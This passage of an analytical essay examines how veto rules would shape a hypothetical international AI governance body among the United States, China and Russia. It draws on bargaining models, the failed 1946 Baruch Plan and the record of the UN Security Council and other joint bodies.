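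Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, calls a person or group a veto player if a policy can't change without their agreement. Change becomes harder as veto players multiply and as their views move apart. The Single European Act loosened this constraint in 1987 by letting national ministers pass many laws by a large majority instead of unanimously. Tsebelis recounts in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (2000) that hundreds of laws followed and the single market was complete within five years.

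An extra veto doesn't always matter. Suppose an agreement caps training runs at 10^26 FLOP. One power wants a cap of 10^27 and another wants 10^28, and each prefers whichever cap is closer to its own choice, measured in factors of ten. The first would accept any higher cap up to 10^28 and the second any up to 10^30, so they can agree on any increase up to 10^28. A third power whose preferred cap lies between theirs would accept all of those too, so its veto changes nothing. But if the third power wants to keep the cap at 10^26, it will block every increase. Russia's veto would therefore matter only when Russia's preference fell outside the range between those of the United States and China. That could happen often, because a country so far behind might well prefer a lower cap than either of them.

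A member can also demand something in return for its consent. If a proposal is worth 3 to each of two powers but leaves the third worse off by 1, the third can ask for anything between 1 and 6 in return for its vote. In *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining*, Miettinen and Vanberg (2023) model negotiators who announce beforehand that they will reject any offer below a certain level. Under unanimity, a wasteful outcome is always possible. A good outcome is possible only if there are few negotiators, as there would be with three powers, and their announcements are likely enough to bind them.

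In the bargaining model of *Voting and vetoing* (1996), countries without a veto get none of the gains from the committee's decisions. The Netherlands, whose machines print the most advanced chips, would have little reason to help a body in which only the three powers held vetoes, unless the treaty itself gave the Netherlands its share of the benefits.

A veto's value depends on what the other members could do without the body. Voeten (2001), in *Outside Options and the Logic of Security Council Action*, studies a superpower that can act alone or with an ally if the UN Security Council refuses. This ability helps it win agreements that others would otherwise veto, though usually not on the terms it likes best.

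Suppose two powers are choosing a policy on a scale from 0 to 10. The policy now stands at 0, which is exactly what the first power wants, while the second wants 10. If neither can act alone, the first will veto every change. But if the second can impose 10 by itself, and doing so is as bad for it as giving up 3 points on the scale, it will accept any agreement at 7 or above. The first would rather have 7 than 10, so they can settle between the two. If the first doubts that the second will act alone, though, it may veto the deal and end up with 10. Good Authority's *All this has happened before … and it will happen again* (2013) applies Voeten's logic to that year's American-Russian plan to remove Syria's chemical weapons.

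For AI, acting alone would mean building advanced systems outside the agreement. The United States could threaten this more convincingly than China because it has more compute, while Russia could hardly threaten it at all. As in Gan's model, though, the threat stops working if rivals think Washington is too afraid of a race to start one.

### Five decisions a member might block

The effect of a veto depends on the default outcome, which is what happens when the body fails to decide. Members of an AI body might vote on five kinds of decision.

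| Decision | What happens if one member blocks it | Who is likely to gain |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the rules | The old rules stay in force | Members that the old rules suit |
| Allowing an activity | Nobody may start it | Members that are cautious or behind |
| Ordering an inspection | The inspectors stay away | A member with secrets, whether or not it is cheating |
| Finding a breach | The accused officially remains in good standing | The accused |
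| Imposing a penalty | The body leaves the breach unpunished | The accused |

A veto can stop dangerous AI training when members vote on whether to allow it, but it can also protect that training when they vote on whether to punish it. Suppose that nobody may train a system using more than 10^27 FLOP unless all three powers agree. If an American company asks to train one and Russia votes no, the system stays unbuilt. If China trains one without asking and then vetoes the penalty, the body does nothing.

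A veto over permission is therefore almost the control itself, and engineers are working on hardware keys that would build it into the chips. But a member that is far behind in AI loses little by refusing every request, even for safe and useful systems, so it can demand large concessions in return for its consent. The veto also does not restrain anyone who goes ahead without asking for permission.

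A veto over changes to the rules can keep the members' original limits in place even as those limits become less effective. A cap in FLOP, for example, gets weaker as algorithms improve. If the compute needed for a given result halves each year, then after three years a company can do under the cap what would have taken eight times the cap at the start. Tsebelis writes that "default solution" is a more accurate term than "status quo", and that a body needs to be able to act quickly when the default is worse than the present. Negotiators could change the default by writing a cap that falls every year unless the members vote to keep it unchanged.

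Amendments may also need more approvals than the number of members suggests. Tsebelis counts the House, the Senate and the president as three separate veto players in American lawmaking. A change to a treaty would normally need a two-thirds vote in the Senate.

In 1945 the great powers issued a joint statement on the veto, which the United Nations reprints in its record of Council practice. They accepted that any seven of the eleven members could bring a dispute up for discussion, but they wanted a veto over investigations because an investigation might begin a chain of events that ended in enforcement. For the same reason, an accused state that can veto an inspection doesn't need to block the later steps. Without an inspection there may be no evidence, and without evidence the members have little basis for finding a breach or punishing one.

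When a veto blocks a finding of cheating, other governments have a harder time persuading their own voters, or the countries that supply the cheat with chips, to act, even if they believe what their spies tell them. In the repeated game described earlier, the resulting delay lengthens the time a cheat can expect to have before others respond.

### How often proposals would pass

Suppose each member approves a proposal with probability 0.8, independently of the others. If there are three members and each has a veto, 51% of proposals pass (0.8³). If two votes out of three are enough, 90% pass. With five members who each have a veto, 33% pass.

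Real votes aren't independent, so the share of proposals that pass depends on how much the members' objections overlap. If each of the three members objects to a fifth of proposals, 80% pass when they all object to the same ones, but only 40% pass when their objections never overlap. Members can also let through a decision they dislike only mildly. In the Security Council, an abstention doesn't count as a veto, and *The Procedure of the UN Security Council*, a handbook, records that a resolution passed in 2020 with four of the five permanent members abstaining. If each member in the example abstained on half of the proposals it disliked, and votes were independent, 73% of proposals would avoid a veto.

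Members don't vote independently when the vote is about one of them, because an accused member never approves its own penalty. It may also have an ally that always votes with it. The table shows how often a measure would take effect if each remaining member still approved with a probability of 0.8.

| Voting rule | Ordinary proposal | Penalty on a member | Penalty on a member with a loyal ally |
|---|---|---|---|
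| Three members, all must agree | 51% | 0% | 0% |
| Three members, two must agree | 90% | 64% | 0% |
| Five members, all must agree | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| Five members, three must agree | 94% | 82% | 51% |
| Three members, takes effect unless all vote to stop it | 99% | 96% | 80% |

If China and Russia protected each other, a three-member body could not punish either of them, even by majority vote. They could also outvote the United States whenever they agreed. A five-member body would make punishment possible, but China and Russia would want to know who the other two members were before agreeing to it.

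### Alternatives to a plain veto

The last row of the table describes a reverse veto, under which a measure takes effect unless members vote to stop it, and any one member can block that vote. In World Trade Organization disputes, a ruling stands unless every member rejects it, including the country that won. The United States accepted that rule in the 1990s but later blocked the appointment of new appeal judges until the appeals body could no longer hear cases. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran used a reverse veto to let a single power bring back UN sanctions.

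Under a reverse veto, the accuser alone can keep a penalty in force. This makes punishment likely even when the accused has allies, but it also lets one hostile rival punish an innocent state. Great powers have accepted that risk when the penalty was a tariff or when the target was a weaker country. They would be much less likely to accept it if the penalty could shut down their own AI industries.

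Another approach is to make the accused member abstain. Article 27(3) of the UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain in some votes. According to the American Historical Association, a permanent member may not vote on how to settle its own dispute peacefully, but it may vote on sanctions against itself. Security Council Report's *In Hindsight* (2014) lists four conditions for mandatory abstention: the decision must concern peaceful settlement, it must not be merely procedural, there must be a dispute, and the member must be a party to it.

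Members have contested nearly all of those conditions. When Syria and Lebanon brought a complaint against France and Britain in 1946, the two powers denied that it was a dispute, although they chose to abstain. Some members wanted to treat the question of whether a dispute existed as procedural, since a permanent member could otherwise veto the answer and avoid having to abstain. The Council never settled the point. In 1951, Egypt argued that five members that had complained about its restrictions on shipping in the Suez Canal were parties to Israel's complaint about the same restrictions. All five voted anyway. If they had abstained, only six of the eleven members would have been left to vote, one fewer than the Council needed to decide anything.

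According to Security Council Report, no member has abstained under the Security Council's obligatory abstention rule since 1960. In March 2014, Russia vetoed a draft resolution that declared the coming referendum in Crimea invalid and called for a peaceful settlement. Sievers and Daws (2017) point out in *Vote on Ukraine/Crimea in context of Article 27(3)* that nobody at the meeting said Russia had to abstain. Interest in the rule has grown since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and Kato (2025) looks for a reading of the Charter that would revive it in *Revitalizing the obligatory abstention rule in the UN Security Council*.

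An AI treaty could define the accused more clearly than the UN Charter defines a party to a dispute. The harder problem is that if the accused had to abstain, the other two members would decide. The United States, for example, would have to let China and Russia judge it. In 1945 the great powers accepted compulsory abstention only for decisions that stopped short of enforcement, and they later stopped observing that rule.

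Weighted votes have a better record. The online survey *lit review of some international organisations* notes that the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank have used them since they were founded. But the weights often still give a member a veto. The IMF's most important decisions need 85% of the votes, and the United States holds more than 15%, so it can block them alone.

In an AI body, votes in proportion to compute would let the United States decide everything alone, so China would refuse. Suppose instead that China and the United States each had 45 votes, Russia had 10, and a decision needed 67. Every decision would then need both China and the United States, and their combined votes would be enough to pass it, so Russia's votes could never change a result. That might suit the two states with nearly all the compute, but Russia would probably prefer to stay out.

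A double majority requires a proposal to win two counts. The European Union, for example, passes many laws only with the support of 55% of its governments, representing 65% of its population. If an AI body required the support of two of the three powers, together holding half of the world's compute, no decision could pass without the United States, but the United States and Russia could outvote China. China might accept a second count by population, which would favour it, but then the United States would object. With so few members, negotiators can work out who would win under each formula, so each power will hold out for one under which it can't lose.

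An agreement can also remove the vote. Its members could decide in advance that chip shipments to a country stop automatically if it keeps inspectors out for 30 days. Neither the accused country nor its ally could then veto the penalty. But a faulty trigger could punish an innocent country. A monitoring system that gave a false alarm in 1% of months would have a 45% chance of doing so within five years. A great power might accept automatic penalties that were mild at first and easy to reverse, with a trigger that both sides could check, such as inspectors being refused entry.

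The League of Nations shows the risk of asking members for stronger commitments. Every member of its Council had a veto, but Article 10 of its Covenant also committed members to defend one another's territory. American senators feared that this duty would apply without their vote, and the United States never joined. The League thus lost its most powerful prospective member over a duty that, according to James, proved unenforceable.

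### Whether a body with vetoes is worth having

Critics of the veto can point out that an AI body would exist to restrain three countries, and a veto would exempt those three. The body could still discipline the Netherlands or Brazil, but they aren't close to building anything that the great powers fear. When Japan invaded Manchuria in 1931, it vetoed the League's resolution condemning it and then left. A powerless AI body could be worse than none, because an honest member might hold back for years, believing that the body was monitoring the others, while a cheat blocked inspections, disputed the evidence and trained its system. Since that system might give the cheat a permanent lead, a penalty imposed after the deadlock could come too late to have any effect.

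Defenders of the veto can answer that two powers have no police to enforce a vote against a third, and that a nuclear-armed state won't surrender its data centers because it was outvoted. *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations* (Maggi and Morelli, 2003) models countries that obey a decision only if they expect to gain from continued cooperation. It assumes that action works only if every member takes part, which is roughly true of a pause in AI development. Majority rule is usually best in the model if members care enough about the future, but if they care less, unanimity is the best rule they can sustain.

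In one of Maggi and Morelli's examples, two countries decide whether to act together. If they act, a country that supports the proposal gains 0.5 overall and a country that opposes it loses 0.2. Each country is equally likely to support or oppose any given proposal. If they act whenever at least one of them wants to, each gains 0.2 per decision on average, compared with 0.125 under unanimity. But a country that opposes the decision can avoid its loss by refusing to comply. If refusal ends all future cooperation, it will comply only if it values the next decision at least 50% as much as the present one. If an opponent lost 0.4 instead of 0.2, it would have to value the next decision at least 73% as much.

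Maggi and Morelli find that members with a moderate concern for the future should use unanimity for important questions and majority rule for minor ones, so higher stakes make it harder to give up the veto. In their model, a growing organisation may switch from unanimity to majority rule but never back, so a veto at the start needn't be permanent. The countries in the model don't know in advance which votes they will lose, but China and the United States can already guess, which gives them even less reason to accept majority rule.

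Defenders of the veto are right that the great powers probably would not accept a body able to overrule them, but it doesn't follow that every veto is necessary. James shows that the great powers bargained over the scope of their veto until the last days of the 1945 conference, and that they gave up any right to block discussion. An AI body could likewise allow a veto on some decisions but not others.

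The critics' case against a veto is weakest when the body must approve a larger AI system, because a blocked request leaves the system unbuilt. Their case is stronger when the body must impose penalties, but each member can still cut off chip sales or resume its own training without the others' consent. A believable threat to do so can deter cheating even when the body is deadlocked.

A veto would do the most damage if it could block inspections, because a state has no substitute for looking inside a rival's data center. Negotiators could avoid a vote on each inspection by writing a schedule of routine visits into the treaty and giving each member a fixed number of surprise visits. A government could still turn inspectors away, but it would have to do so openly, and the other members could draw their own conclusions without a vote.

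## The failed 1946 plan for shared control of atomic energy

In 1946 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed putting atomic energy under international control, but they disagreed over whether a great power could veto its own punishment. Only the United States had atomic bombs at the time. Stalin had agreed in December 1945 that the United Nations should create an Atomic Energy Commission, and the General Assembly created it in January 1946. The Commission's twelve members included China, which the Nationalists still governed. The Assembly asked the Commission how to remove atomic weapons from national arsenals and how to protect states that kept the rules from those that broke them.

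### What each side proposed

The American plan began with a report by five consultants to the State Department. They included J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, and David Lilienthal, who ran a government power agency. The report is known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report, after Lilienthal and Dean Acheson, the official whose committee supervised it.

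The consultants thought it unrealistic to rely on a promise not to use atomic weapons and doubted that inspection alone could enforce one. If every country ran its own uranium mines and reactors, inspectors would have to work out what each was for. The consultants wanted an international Atomic Development Authority to do all the dangerous work. Anyone else who opened a uranium mine would then be breaking the rules, whatever the motive, so inspectors would only have to find the mine.

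*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, reprinted by Atomic Archive, proposed that the Authority own or lease the world's useful deposits of uranium and thorium, and mine and refine them. The Authority would also run the plants that made plutonium or separated uranium-235, the materials for bombs, and would research atomic explosives so that no government knew more about them than it did. With a licence, governments and companies could still operate research reactors, make radioactive isotopes and eventually generate power. They would lease "denatured" fuel, which the Authority had mixed with other isotopes to make it hard to use in a bomb.

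The Authority would have no significant army and at most a token guard at its plants. The consultants expected that any country could seize the plants on its own soil. They therefore proposed spreading plants and stockpiles among the powers, so that a country that seized its share would gain no lead. A seizure would also warn the other countries, and the consultants thought the offender would then need at least a year to make enough bombs to affect a war. In terms of the repeated game described earlier, they were trying to make a permanent lead unlikely and to give the victims time to respond.

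The United States would give up its atomic secrets in four steps, according to the covering letter from Acheson's committee published in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946). Other governments would first learn enough to judge the plan, and that knowledge might save a capable country up to a year in a five-year bomb programme. The Authority would receive most of the remaining science when it was founded, industrial methods when it began to run plants, and the design of the bomb last. The United States would have to stop making bombs at some stage, but the committee left the date to Washington.

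President Truman then chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present a plan to the Commission. Baruch kept the Authority but added punishments. In the speech of 14 June reprinted in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he asked for penalties fixed in advance for offences such as owning a bomb, seizing one of the Authority's plants or obstructing its staff. He also insisted that "there must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". He thought there would be too little time for debate, because a country that seized a plant might have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. Once the controls were working and the punishments were in place, but not before, the United States would stop making bombs and the treaty would settle what happened to existing ones.

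Baruch proposed in his speech to put uranium and thorium under the Authority's "dominion", with the form of control depending on the deposit. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021) that he shifted mining and refining to private industry, but his speech was vaguer than that.

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later with a plan that reversed the order, putting disarmament first. Countries would promise never to make or use atomic weapons and would destroy any they had within three months of the treaty taking effect. They would keep their own mines and plants and punish violators under their own laws. Two committees under the Security Council would organise the exchange of information and monitor compliance, and the veto would apply. In July Gromyko said critics had misread him on punishment. According to N.Z. Press Association's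 *Atomic Energy Control*, he told a private meeting that the Council could also impose sanctions, and that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection.

| | Acheson–Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium and thorium | The Authority owns or leases the deposits and mines them | The Authority controls them, in a form to be settled | States keep them |
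| Plants that make bomb material | The Authority owns and runs them | The Authority manages them and owns what they make | States keep them |
| Research reactors | States and companies, under licence | States and companies, under licence | States keep them |
| American bombs | Production stops at a later stage | Production stops once controls and punishments are in place | Gone within three months |
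| Punishment of a great power | No set penalties, but other states have warning and plants of their own | Set penalties, with no veto | Its own courts, or the Security Council with a veto |

The Spectator (1946) observed that the kind of control the United States proposed implied an authority to which every state must surrender sovereign rights. This authority would still have fallen short of a world government. It would have made the final decisions about mines and reactors, but the members would have kept their armies and, under Baruch's version, punished violators themselves.

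### The vote and the end of the talks

The Soviet position on inspection softened in the autumn. The historian David Holloway traces the change through Stalin's papers in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. In October a scientific adviser, Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, warned Moscow that the Soviet Union appeared to oppose verification altogether. Vyacheslav Molotov, the foreign minister, attacked Baruch's plan later that month as a way to preserve the American monopoly, but in November he proposed special inspection bodies within the Security Council system, and Stalin approved.

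On 30 December 1946, ten members of the Commission, including the United States, Britain, France and China, voted for a report that contained Baruch's main proposals. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained (Kihss, 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, New York Herald Tribune). Gromyko accepted that inspectors could make decisions by majority in appropriate cases, but he would not give up the veto over sanctions. He said this would contradict the UN Charter.

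The UN Atomic Energy Commission's vote only sent a report to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto it. Even without that veto, creating the proposed Atomic Development Authority would have required a treaty, and nobody could make the Soviet Union sign one.

The Council returned the matter to the Commission in March 1947. The Commission issued a second report that September and a third in May 1948, in which the negotiators admitted a stalemate (Wu 1972, *The Baruch Plan*, a study for Congress). The next month the Soviet Union vetoed an American resolution to approve the reports. It later offered to let the ban on weapons and the controls take effect at the same time, but still rejected the majority's plan. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949, and the talks stopped that November.

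### Why the plan failed

Kihss called the veto over punishments the only major point of disagreement. Several Americans at the time thought the veto hardly mattered. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, argued that if a country broke the treaty, the others would be free to do whatever they thought necessary, including going to war. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann made similar objections. Zaidi and Dafoe agree and call the veto "strategically irrelevant".

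That goes a little too far, because blocking a formal finding of guilt can delay the response. The Soviet Union also had good reason to fear majority rule. It had just lost a vote by ten to nothing, and Skobel'tsyn expected any control agency to be American in practice. Under Baruch's rules, the same majority could have given legal backing to a war against the Soviet Union. Baruch had told the American public so often that removing the veto was essential that he had little room to compromise.

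The order of steps was a more serious obstacle. Baruch wanted an early survey of the world's uranium and thorium. Wallace noted that the Soviet Union's only bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its uranium and of its scientific progress. The United States wanted the Soviet Union to give up both before it decided whether to continue, while keeping its own bombs, factories and bombers. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", since Washington could have abandoned the process partway through without losing much. Gromyko's plan was just as lopsided, because it would have required the United States to destroy its bombs before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was building.

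Both sides faced a severe commitment problem that no timetable could have removed entirely. Once the United States had explained how to make a bomb, it could not take the knowledge back, and the Soviet Union could not hide its mines again after a survey. But the Americans could have rebuilt their bombs after giving them up, because they would still have known how. Starting the ban and the controls on the same day would not have helped much, because a ban can begin overnight while a system of control takes years to build.

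Inspection was at least as difficult. Stalin opposed letting foreign missions work inside the Soviet Union. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any inspections that would have told the Americans enough without seeming to threaten the Soviet state's survival. Coe and Vaynman found the same trade-off in other arms negotiations. The Soviet fear was reasonable. American planners knew so little about the country that they struggled to choose targets, and a survey of mines and plants would have given them a target list. Generals such as Curtis LeMay favoured attacking before Moscow had a bomb. Stalin's approval of inspection bodies in November is therefore weak evidence that he would have let inspectors go where they needed to.

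Stalin also wanted his own bomb, and had ordered a crash programme to build one in August 1945, five months before the consultants first met. Holloway concludes that the care Stalin and Molotov took over the negotiations doesn't mean they thought an agreement was possible or even desirable. Gromyko, who conducted the talks, was certain that Stalin would not have given up his bomb, though he was recalling this forty years later. He added that Stalin knew Truman would not give up atomic weapons either, so Stalin may have refused partly because he expected the United States to keep its own.

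According to Zaidi and Dafoe, the American administration had lost hope in international control by the middle of 1946 and kept negotiating for propaganda value. Baruch's team preferred no deal to a compromise because they expected to stay ahead for decades. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, usually said that the Soviet Union would need twenty years. Two senior science officials, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had put the Anglo-American lead at no more than three or four years, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, and their estimate was right. Groves was secretly trying to buy up the world's uranium while his government proposed to share it. In December 1945 he claimed that an Anglo-American trust controlled 97% of world output.

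The other obstacles partly caused the bad faith. Neither government bargained seriously over a deal it expected to collapse, as Fearon's model would predict. But Zaidi and Dafoe find strong signs that the consultants believed in their plan. Historians know more about American motives than Soviet ones because they have had far more American material to work with.

### Whether giving way on the veto would have helped

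Even if Baruch had dropped his demand on the veto in June, or Moscow had accepted it, the Soviet Union would still have had to let foreigners manage its uranium and reactors while the United States kept its bombs until a later stage. Soviet objections also went beyond the veto. OSTI, an office of the US Department of Energy, says the Soviet Union abstained because the plan did not prohibit the bomb.

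In the autumn, the Soviet Union accepted majority decisions by inspectors, a real concession on paper, but the two sides came no closer to a treaty. This partial test suggests that an American concession on sanctions would probably have achieved as little, though it might still have been worth making. The dispute over the veto gave Moscow a respectable reason to refuse, which even delegates friendly to the plan could understand. Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that some of them privately called Baruch's clause "unrealistic" on the day he proposed it. Without the clause, the Soviet Union would have had to accept or reject foreign control of its uranium, and Washington would have learned more about what Moscow wanted.

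Zaidi and Dafoe think the plan's failure was overdetermined, meaning it had more causes than were needed. They doubt that better diplomacy would have saved the plan, and suggest that success would have taken much larger changes, such as a Soviet Union content with a junior role or leaders far more afraid of an arms race. Stalin's bomb programme and his refusal to open the country would probably have been enough on their own to make the plan fail. The order of its steps could also have made it fail, even if both governments had been sincere.

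### What a single case can show about AI

We can't infer from one failure how often such attempts fail. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that a single shock could have changed the outcome. They mention one historian's speculation that if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating. They recommend studying how people made their decisions and giving less weight to the result.

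In 1946 the United States, the only country with atomic bombs, formally proposed to hand its most dangerous factories to an international body. This suggests that ideas that normally look naive can become official policy after a big enough shock. But support for the plan was shallow. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, changed his mind several times and argued for cooperation most strongly just before he retired. By 1947, Oppenheimer wanted the United States to leave the talks.

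Secrecy also kept officials from knowing what they were bargaining over. One American war plan of January 1946 assumed 196 bombs when the country had about seven. The consultants had full access to the facts, but they put too much hope in denatured fuel, which contains added material meant to make it unusable in bombs. Their report admitted that a country could remove this material with enough effort, and Zaidi and Dafoe say that the idea has not worked out since.

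Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that the United States and the Soviet Union would have found a balanced bargain more easily if they had been equally strong. This seems to conflict with the models of an AI race by Gan and by Roussel and colleagues, in which near equals are the most likely to race. Both could be right, because equals can agree on fair terms more easily, but each also has a better chance of getting ahead by breaking them.

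The American plan would be harder to copy for AI, partly because private companies develop most advanced AI and own most of the chips. In 1946 governments paid for and controlled atomic technology, so Truman could offer the main American plants to an international authority without asking shareholders. Atomic energy also had little proven commercial value, whereas an authority that took over the most powerful AI systems would be taking products that people already use and pay for. Inspectors could have treated the existence of an unlicensed uranium mine as proof of cheating, but they could not treat a large data center that way. The world had also seen Hiroshima by 1946, while governments may have to decide about AI without a comparable demonstration of the danger.

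AI also has more than one leader. In 1946 the United States had a monopoly on the atomic bomb, and this caused most of the quarrel over timing. Today the United States and China both have advanced systems they could limit and secrets they would have to reveal, so they could move in matching steps. But neither can offer to give up a monopoly in return for the other joining. The stakes may also keep rising. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that extra nuclear weapons add little once a country can reliably retaliate, while AI has no obvious point at which more of it stops being useful.

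The pace of change may be the hardest difference to plan for. The atomic negotiations lasted 41 months, and the Soviet Union took four years to build a bomb after Stalin ordered the crash programme. AI talks of the same length would last ten times as long as the present lag between closed models and open-weight ones. The consultants of 1946 expected new discoveries to move the line between safe and dangerous work, and wanted the Authority to do its own research so that it would notice first. An AI body would need researchers at least as good as those in the leading companies, and it might have to redraw the line several times a year.

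## Bodies that rival powers have run together

The 1946 plan failed before anyone built the authority it described. But rival powers created other joint bodies after 1945, and several survived wars and walkouts. Few tried to limit anything their strongest members badly wanted, so it matters what each was for and what happened when its members disagreed.

| Body and subject | Which of the three powers take part | How it decides | If members can't agree | What it achieved | How it failed or ended |
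|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Security Council: peace and security | All three | Nine of 15 votes and no veto | Nothing new happens, and temporary mandates expire | About 2,800 resolutions | It has never imposed sanctions on a permanent member |
| Allied Control Council: occupied Germany | United States and Soviet Union | All four occupying powers agree | Each power runs its own zone | Repealed Nazi laws and approved air routes to Berlin | Stopped working in March 1948 |
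| Berlin Air Safety Centre: flights around Berlin | United States and Soviet Union | Controllers from four powers apply agreed rules | The existing rules continue | Kept aircraft apart for almost 45 years | Closed in 1990, when Germany reunited |
| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA): civilian nuclear sites | All three | Majority of a 35-member Board, or two thirds on some matters | Inspections already agreed continue | Monitors nuclear material in most countries | It relies on the Security Council for enforcement |
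| Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) | All three | Two thirds of a 41-member Executive Council, but three quarters to stop a challenge inspection | The challenge inspection goes ahead | Verified the destruction of over 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons | No member has ever requested a challenge inspection |
| Antarctic Treaty | All three | Consensus of 29 states | Old rules stay, and any of the 29 may still inspect | Kept military bases and mining out | Single members block new protections |
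| International Space Station | United States and Russia | Consensus, with the United States in the lead | Each partner controls its own modules | Crews aboard without a break since 2000 | The partners plan to retire it around 2030 |
| Iran nuclear deal | All three, until the United States left in 2018 | One permanent member can bring back UN sanctions | Sanctions return | Held down Iran's enrichment for several years | Russia and China reject the return of sanctions |

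### What the Security Council does despite its vetoes

Permanent members cast 320 vetoes on 264 drafts and amendments between 1946 and the end of 2025, according to Security Council Report's *Living with the Veto* (2026). These totals can exaggerate how much more obstructive Russia has been than the United States. The Soviet Union used 51 of its vetoes to keep countries out of the UN, sometimes the same country several times, as Sievers and Daws point out in *Veto statistics adjusted to show votes on issues of international peace*.

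| Permanent member | All vetoes to the end of 2025 | Without votes on UN membership |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union and Russia | 155 | 104 |
| United States | 94 | 87 |
| United Kingdom | 30 | 30 |
| China | 21 | 19 |
| France | 18 | 18 |

The table leaves out two vetoes in private votes on the choice of Secretary-General. Russia has vetoed at least three more drafts in 2026, two of them together with China.

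Members of the UN Security Council vetoed 30 drafts in the 25 years to 2014 and 37 in the next ten years, tripling the yearly rate. Every veto China has cast since 2007 has accompanied a Russian one. But China often abstains when Russia vetoes alone, as it did in February 2022 when Russia blocked a draft condemning its own invasion of Ukraine. China might therefore not always protect Russia in an AI body, though Russia wouldn't need protection if it had its own veto.

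Even so, the Council has adopted more than ten resolutions for every proposal that a member vetoed. Before 1990 it created only two sanctions regimes, one against Southern Rhodesia and the other an arms embargo on South Africa. Britain vetoed seven drafts on Rhodesia, and Britain, France and the United States together vetoed ten on South Africa and Namibia. A power that blocks the harshest penalties may therefore let milder ones through, at least when the target is a small country. The Council later authorised a war to drive Iraq out of Kuwait, and Russia, China and the United States voted together for sanctions on North Korea.

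Concessions don't always prevent a veto. In April 2026, supporters of a resolution on reopening the Strait of Hormuz repeatedly weakened it in the hope that Russia and China would abstain, but both vetoed it (Associated Press, *Russia and China veto watered-down UN resolution aimed at reopening the Strait*, 2026). Veto counts also leave out proposals that governments dropped because they expected a veto.

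The veto is also very hard to remove. All five permanent members must ratify any amendment to the UN Charter, so each can block the loss of its own veto. Organisations in Maggi and Morelli's model can eventually drop their vetoes, but the Security Council has kept the same five vetoes for 80 years. Negotiators who accept a temporary veto in an AI treaty would need to write its end date into the treaty, because they probably couldn't add one later.

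### Mandates that expire

Recent votes on Western Sahara, a territory that Morocco annexed in 1975, show how much the default outcome matters. An American draft would have ended the UN's peacekeeping mission there in April 2027 and replaced it with a political one. Russia vetoed it on 30 October 2026. A Russian draft to extend the mission by a year then won only three votes, according to Lederer (2026), in *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated*. Both powers had proposed to keep the peacekeepers for at least another six months. But because neither draft passed, the mission's mandate ran out the next day, ending 35 years of peacekeeping.

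Gaston, in *Beyond the Veto*, warns that the closure may leave the UN without a way to monitor the ceasefire line and calm incidents there. Gaston adds that divisions among the permanent members have made it much harder to create missions and to keep existing ones.

Monitoring bodies have been especially vulnerable to vetoes. In late 2017 Russia cast three vetoes that shut down a team investigating who had used chemical weapons in Syria. In March 2024 it vetoed the renewal of the experts who monitored sanctions on North Korea. *Security Council*, the Dag Hammarskjöld Library's list of vetoes, gives both dates. The sanctions stayed in force because they had no expiry date, but the experts' mandate had to be renewed, so one veto was enough to end it.

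Since 2022, the General Assembly has had to meet within ten working days of any Security Council veto. Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026) notes that this debate forces the vetoing member to explain itself but can't override the veto. An AI treaty could prevent a veto from ending inspections by giving its inspectors a permanent mandate, or one that continues unless the members vote to end it.

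### A council that stopped and an office that continued

After the Second World War, the American, British, French and Soviet commanders governed Germany together through the Allied Control Council. It could act only if all four agreed. On 20 March 1948 the Soviet commander, Marshal Vasily Sokolovsky, walked out and never came back. As Academic.ru's *Allied Control Council* explains, this effectively shut the Council down, although nobody formally dissolved it.

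Walking out of the Allied Control Council was easy because each commander already held supreme authority in his own zone. When the Council stopped meeting, each power went on governing its part of Germany as it liked, and within two years there were two German states. An AI body would have the same weakness if deadlock returned every decision to the national governments, because a member that wanted to race would lose nothing by walking out.

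The Berlin Air Safety Centre, a small office, outlasted the Council. It managed air traffic over the city and in the three corridors, each twenty miles wide, that the Council had approved in 1945 between Berlin and the western zones. Air force officers from all four powers worked there around the clock until 31 December 1990, according to Fandom's *Berlin Air Safety Center*. Soviet officers kept working there in 1948 and 1949, while their government blockaded Berlin on the ground and American and British aircraft flew in food and coal through the same corridors.

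The two bodies had the same members, with the same relations between them, so the difference must lie mostly in what they did. The Control Council had to decide how Germany would be governed, which was what the powers disagreed about. The Safety Centre had to stop aircraft from colliding, and all four powers flew there. Its officers also worked from rules their governments had already accepted, so they seldom needed a new decision. Reunited Germany still needed the Centre briefly, and an agreement in the British foreign ministry's treaty archive (FCDO, 1991) kept its equipment and staff in service for four more weeks for reasons of air safety.

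The Safety Centre helped both sides avoid an accident that neither wanted, but it didn't restrain anyone or persuade Moscow to let the aircraft through. The Soviet Union could have closed the corridors by force at any time and chose not to, presumably because shooting down American aircraft might have started a war.

The other survivor was Spandau Prison, where the four powers held Nazi leaders convicted at Nuremberg. By 1966 only Rudolf Hess was left. The western governments were willing to release him, but the Soviet Union refused, so the four armies took turns guarding him until he died in 1987. Because the prison stayed open by default, one member's refusal was enough to keep it running.

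### Inspections that no power can veto

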